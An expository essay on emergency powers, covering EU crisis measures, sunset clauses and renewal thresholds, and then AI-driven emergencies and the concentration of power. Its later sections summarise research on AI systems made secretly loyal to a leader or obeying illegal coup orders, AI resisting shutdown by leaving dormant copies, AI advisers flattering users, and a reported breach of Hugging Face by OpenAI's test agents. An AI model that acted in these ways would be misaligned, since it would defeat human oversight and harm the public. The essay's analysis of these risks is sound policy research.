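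Counting staff or money can also miss changes in what a government may do, which Higgs cared about more than what it spends. The War Production Board closed within months of the end of the war, but American employers still withhold income tax from wages, as Congress required in 1943. Higgs found no ratchet in the depression of the 1890s, when the federal government took on few new powers. He attributed this to a widespread belief in limited government.

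### Fifteen years of European crises

The European Union offers a long test of whether emergency authority is handed back, because its crises since 2010 have overlapped and every transfer of authority needed a stated legal basis. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and both the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must approve it. In severe economic difficulties, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without Parliament's approval, if at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population agree.

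| Measure | Legal route | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large euro rescue fund, 2010 | Company owned by euro governments | June 2013 | A permanent fund replaced it |
| Smaller rescue fund, 2010 | Article 122 | None | Still available |
| Relocation of 160,000 asylum seekers, 2015 | Council emergency decisions | September 2017 | Lapsed, but a permanent scheme followed in 2024 |
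| Common supervision of large banks, 2014 | Unanimous Council vote | None | Permanent |
| European Border and Coast Guard, 2016 | Ordinary law | None | Permanent, and enlarged in 2019 |
| Emergency money for vaccines, 2020 | Article 122 | January 2022 | Lapsed, but a permanent health emergency office followed |
| Loans to protect jobs, 2020 | Article 122 | December 2022 | Lapsed |
| Borrowing for pandemic recovery, 2020 | Article 122 and a decision that every member state ratified | December 2026 | Repayment can last until 2058 |
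| Cap on electricity producers' revenues, 2022 | Article 122 | June 2023 | Lapsed |
| Cap on gas prices, 2022 | Article 122 | January 2024 | Renewed once, then lapsed in January 2025 |
| Joint gas purchasing, 2022 | Article 122 | December 2023 | Renewed, then replaced by a permanent scheme |
| Defense loans, 2025 | Article 122 | December 2030 | In use, with a successor under discussion |

Seven of these twelve measures have passed their planned end dates. The emergency version of each ended, sometimes after a renewal. Four led to something permanent, and the other three ended without a permanent replacement. All three measures that began without an end date still exist. The table isn't a random sample, but it suggests that the expiry of an emergency law is too easy a test of whether authority was handed back.

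Undoing a permanent transfer can be harder than making it. The governments agreed unanimously to give the European Central Bank supervision of the largest banks, and they would need another unanimous vote to take it back. One government that likes the arrangement can therefore keep it in place. By contrast, emergency measures with an end date lapse unless supporters assemble a majority to continue them.

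Short end dates have a drawback, however. The first large euro fund could lend up to €440 billion, but it was due to stop making new loans after three years. That gave little reassurance to investors deciding whether to lend to Spain or Italy for ten years. The permanent fund that opened in 2012 gave them more.

Some of the growth might also have come without a crisis, since European officials had discussed a common border guard years before more than a million migrants and refugees arrived in 2015. But the border agency, Frontex, had only about 300 staff that year, and the 2019 law provided for a corps of 10,000 by 2027, including the first uniformed officers employed directly by the agency. The earlier trend seems very unlikely to have produced so large a force so soon.

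### Failing forward

Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier proposed an explanation in *Failing Forward?* (2016). They argued that integration proceeds in a cycle:

1. A crisis threatens something that all the governments value, such as the euro.
2. The governments want different solutions, so they agree only on the least that will prevent a collapse.
3. This partial repair leaves a gap.
4. The gap contributes to the next crisis, and the governments transfer a little more authority.

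The euro began without common bank supervision or a rescue fund. In 2010 its member governments agreed on emergency loans, but each country remained responsible for its own banks. When Spain's banks failed, the cost threatened the government's credit, and doubts about that credit further weakened the banks, which held government bonds. The debt and banking crises had become a compound emergency. In 2012 the governments agreed to common supervision, partly because Germany would not let the rescue fund put money directly into banks that national officials supervised. They later added a common procedure for closing failed banks but not common deposit insurance.

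This theory fits the euro crisis well. It explains the pandemic and the war in Ukraine less well, because neither began with a gap in European institutions. In those two cases, gaps can only help explain why governments responded through the EU. Also, not every gap soon causes a crisis. The Commission proposed common deposit insurance in 2015, and the euro area has gone a decade without adopting it and without another crisis on the scale of 2012.

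Precedent may explain the later transfers better. In *More Debt or Less Security?*, Famà links the smaller rescue fund of 2010, the job-protection and recovery borrowing of 2020, and the defense loans of 2025, which all relied on Article 122. The earlier instruments responded to economic crises already under way, whereas the defense loans prepare for a threat. She concludes that common debt is increasingly a structural part of European public finance. The job-protection program lapsed, but officials who wanted to borrow again could point to it as a precedent.

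### Did the governments keep control?

Many political scientists read the same events differently. Christopher Bickerton, Dermot Hodson and Uwe Puetter argued in 2015 that European governments had integrated more closely by making decisions together in their own councils, without giving much more power to the Commission. Finance ministers govern the permanent euro fund, for example, and Germany's share of the votes lets it block any loan.

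The border guard also fits this reading. The Commission wanted the power to send officers to a country that was failing to control its border. The governments gave that decision to the Council instead, and the host country still has to agree to the deployment plan. The defense loans are voluntary. According to Famà, seven countries had not asked for any, and Italy, approved for almost €15 billion, was negotiating to borrow only €4 to 5 billion.

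Some emergency powers have also shrunk. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) compares cases in which international organizations kept such powers with cases in which they lost some of them. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the World Health Organization warned against travel to affected places without their governments' consent, and its members later wrote broader powers into its rules. The UN Security Council had frozen the assets of suspected terrorists without a hearing, but after European judges objected, it created an ombudsperson to review its list of suspects. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the outcome depends largely on whether defenders or critics win the public argument about proportionality, meaning whether the powers suited the threat and went no further than necessary. On this view, the ratchet is a tendency that opponents can resist.

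### Higher authority and executive authority

These readings are easier to reconcile if shifts of authority from national to European institutions are distinguished from shifts from parliaments to executives. The border guard law mainly moved authority from national to European institutions rather than from parliaments to executives, because the European Parliament had to approve it. Article 122 shifts authority to executives even when national governments keep most of the control, because ministers meeting in Brussels can agree on measures that no parliament has to approve.

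National parliaments can reduce this loss. Germany's Constitutional Court required the country's representative on the euro fund to get the Bundestag's consent to major decisions. But Romania's government implemented its part of the defense loans by emergency ordinance. Antena 3's *CCR a decis că Ordonanţa SAFE e constituţională* reports that the speaker of the lower house asked the constitutional court to decide whether this had caused a conflict between government and parliament. The court upheld a law approving changes to the ordinance.

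The joint purchase of vaccines moved authority in both directions. A small team of Commission officials and national experts negotiated for all the member states, according to DeFakto.bg's *Заключение на генерален адвокат* (2026). In 2021, members of the European Parliament asked to see the contracts and the negotiators' declarations that they had no conflicts of interest, but the Commission blacked out names and several clauses. In June 2026, more than four years after the emergency funding ended, an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that the court dismiss the Commission's appeal against a ruling for fuller disclosure, according to Pala's *EU must release more COVID vaccine procurement information, bloc's court adviser says* (2026).

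Lawsuits about the two movements also differ. France's National Assembly objected to the level of authority in the permanent asylum scheme, invoking subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only when member states can't do the job well enough themselves. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) reports that the Advocate General advised rejecting this challenge. The European Parliament's challenge to the defense loans is about who decides at the European level.

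The loan program, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), lets the Commission borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to member states for weapons and other defense equipment. The EU budget guarantees the debt, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. The Council adopted the program under Article 122 in May 2025. Verfassungsblog (2025) described this as part of a trend of using emergency powers without Parliament, which began in the pandemic and strengthened in the energy crisis. Parliament decided that August to sue, arguing that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis.

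In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze examines the usual conditions for using Article 122, which include urgency and a temporary purpose. She finds that SAFE's aims resemble industrial policy, which has its own ordinary procedure, but expects the Court to uphold SAFE anyway. In November 2026, while rejecting Poland's challenges to several climate laws, the Court restated its general test: judges look mainly at a law's aim and content, not its likely effects, which are speculative (the Court of Justice of the EU's *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026)). This gives Parliament an argument, since a plan to expand arms production by 2030 doesn't look much like a temporary emergency measure.

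The case was still pending in May 2026, and a victory for Parliament would not stop the loans at once. Parliament had asked the Court to keep the program's effects. The defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said the loans would continue until an ordinary law replaced the program (Bonini (2026), in *Kubilius*). By late October the Commission had approved the last national plan, and just over €21 billion might remain, according to Origo's *Fontos hír jött Magyarország 5,4 milliárd eurós védelmi beruházási tervéről* (2026). Posner and Vermeule would see another court acting too late. But a ruling could restrict the next use of Article 122, and in June officials were already considering one more round of defense financing (Euronews' *The path to SAFE II* (2026)).

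### Emergency constitutions and disaster deaths

If stronger emergency powers saved many lives, people might reasonably accept governments keeping some of those powers afterwards. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) tested whether stronger powers do save lives, using natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation was a country in a year when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of its people, which gave up to 1,511 observations.

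They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six points. Three concern how easily a government can start an emergency: who declares it, who must consent and what grounds are allowed. The others concern what the executive gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared deaths in countries with different scores, allowing for the number of people affected, population, income, form of government, past deaths and other factors.

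More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this result. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths, but basic rights suffered more where declaring one was easier. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

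It is doubtful that the extra powers caused the extra deaths. Although earthquakes are close to random, countries with a history of coups and weak administration may be more likely to give a president sweeping powers, and they may also have worse hospitals and buildings. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that countries facing more disasters had written stronger powers into their constitutions, which rules out one alternative explanation but not this one. Corruption is another possible explanation. In *Corruption Kills*, Cevik and Jalles (2023) used data on 135 countries from 1980 to 2020 and found more disaster deaths in more corrupt countries. The main controls in the study of constitutions do not include corruption.

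One of the study's results also fits the pretext theory poorly. If governments caused deaths by abusing emergency powers, the link between powers and deaths should be stronger when they had declared an emergency. Governments had done so in 23 percent of the observations, and the link was no different in those cases, although the estimates were imprecise and may have missed a real difference. The study is still useful evidence against the assumption that more powers save more lives, because a large benefit should have appeared somewhere in the data.

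Constitutional limits seem to bind most governments most of the time. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about 13 percent. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. For emergencies with domestic causes, they were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

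### End dates

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone extends it. The end of the European Union's emergency caps on energy revenues and gas prices is encouraging, but gas prices had fallen about 90% from their peak by mid-2023, so few governments had much reason to keep either cap. Legislators also tend to put end dates on measures they expect to be temporary. The best evidence that sunset clauses work would be a case where one ended a power that its holder wanted to keep.

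The Patriot Act is an example of an end date that worked, but slowly. Congress kept renewing the three surveillance powers that it had not made permanent, until they lapsed in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the September 11 attacks. They ended only because the two houses and the president could not agree on terms, and the powers expired automatically without a renewal.

Governments can also end a state of emergency but keep some of the powers it gave them. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It ended in 2017, just after a new law gave the authorities milder versions of several emergency powers, including searches of homes and restrictions on suspects' movements. The new powers were due to expire, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

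### Renewal votes

Legislators rarely refuse to renew emergency powers, although regular votes are meant to make supporters justify them again as conditions change. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 was due to expire after two years, with a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Members renewed its temporary powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. They could accept or reject these powers only as a package, so a member who objected to one had to risk losing the rest to vote against it. The two-year limit probably did more than the votes to end the temporary powers.

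Who must agree to a renewal matters even more. In the United States, the president holds the emergency powers and also decides whether to keep them, extending a national emergency each year by giving notice. Successive presidents have kept the one declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted against his emergency at the Mexican border.

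Keeping emergency authority at a lower level doesn't ensure that it is handed back. Several European countries brought back passport checks at their borders with other member states in 2015. EU law treated these checks as temporary, but Austria renewed some of its checks for a decade. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a government could not go beyond the six-month limit without a new threat, yet Austria continued to renew them. Here a national government held on to emergency authority that EU rules were meant to limit.

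### Rising thresholds

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve a two-month extension, but the second extension would need 60 percent, the third 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. A governing party with 55 of 100 seats could approve the first extension alone, but would need 5 opposition votes for the second, 15 for the third and 25 for each one after that. The rule should therefore end emergency powers that mainly serve the government, but let them continue while most of the opposition still believes the emergency is real.

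South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a majority the first time and by 60 percent after that. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "national disaster" under an ordinary 2002 law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time. The constitution's stricter safeguards therefore never applied, and the state of disaster lasted just over two years without needing an Assembly vote to extend it.

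The EU had a similar experience with unanimity, the strictest threshold. From 2022, the freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves depended on sanctions that all member states had to renew every six months, so any one government could have ended it or demanded something for its vote. In December 2025 the Council removed the need for these renewals by using Article 122 to ban the return of the reserves, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. This protected a policy that most governments wanted, but it also shows that a high threshold gives a majority a reason to look for another legal route. A rising threshold therefore needs to cover all the laws that provide similar powers.

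Overlapping crises make such rules harder to write. If each emergency is timed separately, a government that declares a new one over a flood in the fifth month of an epidemic again needs only a simple majority for powers it already has. Counting all the months together would prevent this, but if an earthquake struck in the seventh month, 21 of 100 legislators could then block emergency powers for the rescue. A reasonable compromise would time the earthquake emergency separately but limit its powers to the stricken area and to tasks such as rescue and shelter.

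## AI-driven emergencies and the concentration of power

End dates and rising thresholds restrain a government only if the people who carry out its orders stop when its legal authority expires. Every emergency ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders, from soldiers to payroll clerks. Advanced AI might eventually do their work. It might also cause emergencies faster than a legislature can meet to vote on them.

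### Too little time to decide

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem of speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier choice.

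An AI-driven speedup could change the course of history because it would not affect everything equally. People would not think ten times faster, and elections and treaty talks would keep much of their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining the same century with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI could force leaders to make hard decisions about engineered pathogens, swarms of armed drones, claims to resources in space and the legal status of digital minds. These would count as concurrent crises because they would compete for the attention of the same few leaders. Some would also be causally linked. For example, fear of a rival's new weapons could lead a country to deploy its own before testing them properly.

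MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that later and better AI could solve some of these problems, but they point out that a group could seize power with AI of intermediate ability and would then control the better systems that followed. Some opportunities also close early. For example, two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI may both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the gains to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

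The remedies can also interfere with one another. Surveillance used to find bioterrorists can also be used to find dissidents. Safety rules that slow one country may help a rival that has none. Merging AI projects may ease a race in which competitors neglect safety, but it concentrates power. This resembles the spillover argument for a common decision-maker, who could weigh these side effects together. But one of the side effects is the decision-maker's own power, which she is badly placed to judge fairly.

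### From an emergency to a power grab

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, which they thought well beyond the AI of the time. An emergency could lead to a coup in four steps:

1. A war, epidemic or natural disaster leads the head of state to put AI systems into the army and the ministries quickly, under emergency powers. Legislators and the public have little time to inspect them.
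2. The systems replace human staff. The head of state argues that, as commander in chief, he should have their obedience. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first.
3. Officials restrict access to the most capable systems for security reasons. The few people at the top keep their own access and can use it to plan political strategy or find gaps in the constitution.
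4. The head of state gives an illegal order. The systems obey, and a strike has little effect because the government no longer depends on the strikers.

Davidson and his coauthors treat loyal AI staff and exclusive access as separate dangers that reinforce each other, so a coup might not need all four steps. The third danger they describe is that a developer's chief executive could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to their successors. A government that installed such systems in a hurry would not know whom they obeyed.

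No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument rests on scenarios. Its first step has the best historical support. Congress took only days to grant broad powers after the attacks of September 2001, and it knew little about how the government would use them. The second step is more doubtful, because generals have good reason to distrust weapons that an enemy might hack. Davidson and his coauthors accept that armies will be cautious, but reply that competition could overcome this caution and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out.

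### When nobody has to cooperate

Human reluctance to obey has been an important check on power, and it also mattered during the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Masao Yoshida kept pumping seawater into a reactor after his headquarters told him to stop. Officials in Miharu refused to take back the iodine tablets they had handed out. An AI system trained to follow headquarters would have turned off the pumps. Reluctance can also check power without anyone refusing, because a leader who expects refusal may never give the order.

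But people often do cooperate with abuses. American soldiers and officials carried out the internment of Japanese Americans, so AI systems should be compared with how often people actually refuse. Developers could also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and a well-designed system might do so more reliably than a frightened official. Forethought recommends writing this requirement into the documents that describe how a system should behave.

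The main weakness of this solution is that copies of one system all make the same choice. Suppose a president gives an illegal order to 1,000 officers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. About 100 will refuse. If he gives it to 1,000 copies of an AI system that has a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 90 percent chance that none will refuse. Real officers influence one another, so their refusals are less independent, but the difference is still large. This difference supports Forethought's recommendation that armies buy AI from several suppliers. With three independent systems, the chance that at least one refuses rises from 10 to about 27 percent.

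Deciding when an AI system should refuse an order is also hard. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires. Genuine emergencies call for unusual orders, such as cutting off a town's power to keep a hospital's on, and a system that refused every unusual order would be useless in one. Soldiers and clerks used to be able to check power by refusing orders, and whoever wrote the system's rules would take over part of that role.

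### The case for central control

Some of the strongest arguments for a single center still concern AI. A town that handles a flood badly mostly harms itself, but a developer that leaks a system able to design pathogens endangers everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of having such a system stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 9.6 percent. A single developer would be safer as long as its own yearly chance of theft was below that.

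The need for secrecy strengthens this argument. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND Corporation research finding that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

Some responses may also require an unusually high authority. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the incidents in which people could still regain control, at great cost, into two kinds. In the accidental kind, AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise them, as trading programs might. The paper recommends circuit breakers for these incidents, automatic shutoffs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Independent operators could each install their own, so no central authority would have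 to act at the critical moment.

In an adversarial emergency, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Here Gruetzemacher recommends escalating deliberately, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and data centers and, in the worst case, the power supply. Dozens of independent authorities would probably struggle to manage this, because one data center left running might undo the other shutdowns. Someone would also have to weigh the shutdown against the harm to patients who depend on electricity.

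Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the controls before eliminating the threat would put everyone back where they started, and that an AI system that resists might leave dormant copies of itself behind. This is a serious problem for any sunset rule, because a government could always claim that another copy might exist. His scheme also doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm what kind it is, which may be the hardest judgment.

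### A response with no spare parts

The last argument for a centralized response is that one missing capability could make the whole response fail. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which a team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a model that is already in use. The team planned to check each against 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.

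Mengesha and colleagues chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, to avoid preparing for only one kind of disaster. Of 15 planning scenarios that FEMA once used, 12 involved terrorism. For each combination of scenario and capability, raters asked whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could provide it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects.

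The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. It judged that all but one of these would generally need to be prepared in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If a government has an independent 95 percent chance of having each of twelve indispensable capabilities ready, it has only a 54 percent chance of having all twelve. Biological and cyber emergencies looked more manageable because existing institutions could handle more of the response.

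These results are very tentative. The team did the rating itself, and nobody rated a capability more than twice. A different team would have chosen different scenarios. The ratings also assume a generally competent government rather than measure what a real one can do. Mengesha and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative, so the figure of 12 out of 13 is best read as a hypothesis about how such emergencies work.

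Even if the hypothesis is right, it mainly supports having someone check the whole list. That person doesn't need to be in charge of every item, but may need the authority to stop one agency from blocking the rest. The team's practical advice is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand. That is sensible, but separate leads for cyberattacks, epidemics and runaway AI would repeat the problem of the wartime czars if all three came at once and needed the same engineers.

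### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines the most ambitious form of centralization, merging the Western AGI projects into one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. The table gives the main effects the merger might have.

| Issue | Likely effect of merging | Main source of doubt |
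|---|---|---|
| Race between Western companies | Less intense | Regulation could also slow it, and companies sometimes compete to be safer |
| Race with China | Unclear | Pooled computing power could extend the American lead, but China might merge its projects too |
| Theft of AI systems | Unclear | One project may have better defenses, but it is a bigger prize |
| Concentration of power | Greater | Good rules could limit it |

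The analysis concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging would probably do more harm than good because of the last row. It is a rough research note and gives no way to weigh a higher risk of dictatorship against a lower risk of theft, but it makes a good case that the benefits of merging are less certain than they look. If China responded by speeding up, merging could even shrink the United States' lead and leave it less time to be careful.

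One of its arguments is that overload, usually seen as a problem, can have a benefit. The one president has limited time and can't follow five projects closely, so each keeps some distance from the government. If there is only one project, it and the government are likely to become closely tied.

Drawing partly on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single American project safer if it happens, without taking a position on whether to merge. Her main proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what existing ones may do. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees could raise safety objections anonymously through a representative, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

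She also recommends an urgent channel for warnings, modeled on a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Prime Minister Kan would have benefited from a similar channel in 2011.

Hamilton would have objected to the board because it resembles the councils he thought would paralyze an executive. But the plan makes it easy to stop work and hard to continue, which is reasonable when a mistake may be irreversible. The Forethought analysis raises a harder objection, that a very powerful project might ignore its checks. A board depends on somebody enforcing its decisions, whereas a rival company can expose dangerous work without the permission of the project's leaders, though it may also keep quiet or cut the same corners. The safeguards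 are clearly worth having if governments merge the projects, but they are a weak reason to merge them.

### Why large centers have less to fear from departures

Competition also restrains a leader because people can leave. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models how this check weakens as a group grows. The members of a group let a leader decide for them and share a fixed cost, κ, equally. Each member's share is smaller in a larger group, but the leader also loses less when a member leaves. In a group of *m* people, a departure raises the leader's share by only κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)].

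Suppose she can exploit one member for a gain of *d* in every round. The member can't leave for *L* rounds and then leaves with probability α. After each round, the arrangement continues with probability δ. The leader does better by treating the member fairly only if

αδ^*L* κ / [*m*(*m* − 1)] ≥ *d*(1 − δ^*L*).

Let κ be 100, *d* be 1, α be one half and δ be 0.9. If members are locked in for one round, the threat of leaving can protect them in groups of up to 21. If they are locked in for ten rounds, the limit falls to five. Protecting sixty people this way would take at least three groups in the first case and twelve in the second. If members cannot leave at all, α is zero and the threat protects nobody.

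An emergency that ties everyone to a single AI project would be close to that last case. But the model omits courts, audits and the possibility that members leave together, any of which could restrain the leader of a larger group.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations in which 30 AI agents played these roles. Several centers kept forming, but authority also became concentrated, leaders exploited members, and members left to form new groups. In identical situations, the larger of two AI models, GPT-6 Sol, began exploiting members more often than the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Ten simulations are too few to support firm conclusions, but they give no reason to assume that a more capable AI leader would be fairer.

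### Governments and companies at the end of 2026

In October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so its report is due around early February 2027.

The force seems designed more to coordinate than to command. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a Wall Street Journal account of the force's charter, reports that industry will remain the main manager of AI risks. The force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. The government can extend the force's work or transfer its functions to an agency, so the temporary force could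 become permanent, as several European emergency measures did.

Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high." His force must therefore both help the United States win a race and judge whether racing is too dangerous. Japan had a similar conflict of interest before 2011, when its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5, based on a memorandum of October 13, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will sort out overlapping investigations and propose enforcement priorities. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors must notify the task force of cases when it asks, unless there is an imminent threat to public safety. This lets the center see the cases without making every urgent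 case wait, which is a better design than Secretary Noem's approval rule. It is too early to know how the notification rule works in practice.

States have passed AI laws separately from the federal government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares these laws with European and Chinese rules. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report incidents.

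| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| European Union's voluntary code | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

A company might have to report one incident to three offices in different forms. Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, could replace these requirements with a single rule. Zhang and colleagues note that preemption generally requires an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order on the subject. A common reporting form would save time in an emergency. But if Congress removed the state duties without creating a federal one, fewer officials would hear about incidents. Something similar happened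 in 2004, when a federal bank regulator overrode state laws against abusive mortgages.

Incident reports are also useful only if the people who receive them can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws assume somebody in government can trace an incident to its source and contain it.

China includes AI incidents in its general system for emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists them alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, updated that September, apply the four phases that Chinese officials already use for other disasters: preparing for them, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. The same guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

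Chinese officials will not have to invent a procedure during an AI crisis, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the country's AI rules still mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures that apply if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Even in this centralized system, a company would often have to give the first warning.

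### When companies decide who gets protected

Companies already make some decisions that look like triage. In 2026 the developer Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

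This was probably faster than waiting for governments to agree on a list, and protecting widely used software also protects its users. But it let a private company decide whose defenses mattered most. A small water utility that was left out had no obvious place to appeal. The bank rescue of 2008 showed that officials can favor people they know without being corrupt, and a company choosing its partners can make the same mistake. Having several AI developers does not solve this if each makes its own list without shared rules.

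Work was divided differently in the response to the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

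Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents nine days after it began. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and did not need OpenAI's permission to speak. If one organization had run both the agents and the systems they attacked, outsiders might have learned of the breach much later or not at all. But OpenAI was best placed to shut the agents down because it controlled them. A shared office that received reports from both companies might have matched Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's records sooner, without needing control over either company.

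### Does AI cure the overloaded center?

AI could greatly reduce the number of decisions that have to wait for a leader. In the earlier example of five emergencies, people had 200 questions a day and rules settled 90 percent of them, so 20 went to the leader. If AI settled 99 percent, only two would reach the leader. But if AI also made events move so fast that there were 2,000 questions a day, the leader would still get 20. The leader's workload shrinks only if the share of questions that need a leader falls faster than the total rises, and nobody knows whether it will.

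In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help but think that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit the pace. A leader could avoid that limit by letting AI decide the last 20 questions too. This would clear her queue, but voters could no longer hold her responsible in the way Hamilton wanted, since she might not know what had been decided in her name.

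Other faults of the center would remain. As with economic planning, faster computers don't settle whose needs matter most. AI advisers may also flatter their users. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an adviser could be built to confirm a politician's views or serve his narrow interests, and politicians already tend to choose human advisers for loyalty. A minister could also use an AI staff to do favors for friends as efficiently as to handle requests for generators.

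Relieving the overload might even make capture worse. Leaders have often handed decisions to others because they could not make them all. Noem's backlog gave her successor one reason to drop her approval rule. A secretary whose AI staff could review every contract within an hour would have much less reason to give up that power, even if she were using it badly.

AI could also strengthen the people who check the executive. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants in sensitive posts often can't use the best AI models available to the public, and they want governments to remove such obstacles early. Legislators and auditors need access too. If only the executive has it, the advantage in speed and information that Posner and Vermeule described will grow. With their own AI systems, legislators and auditors might be able to read every emergency contract on the day the government signs it.
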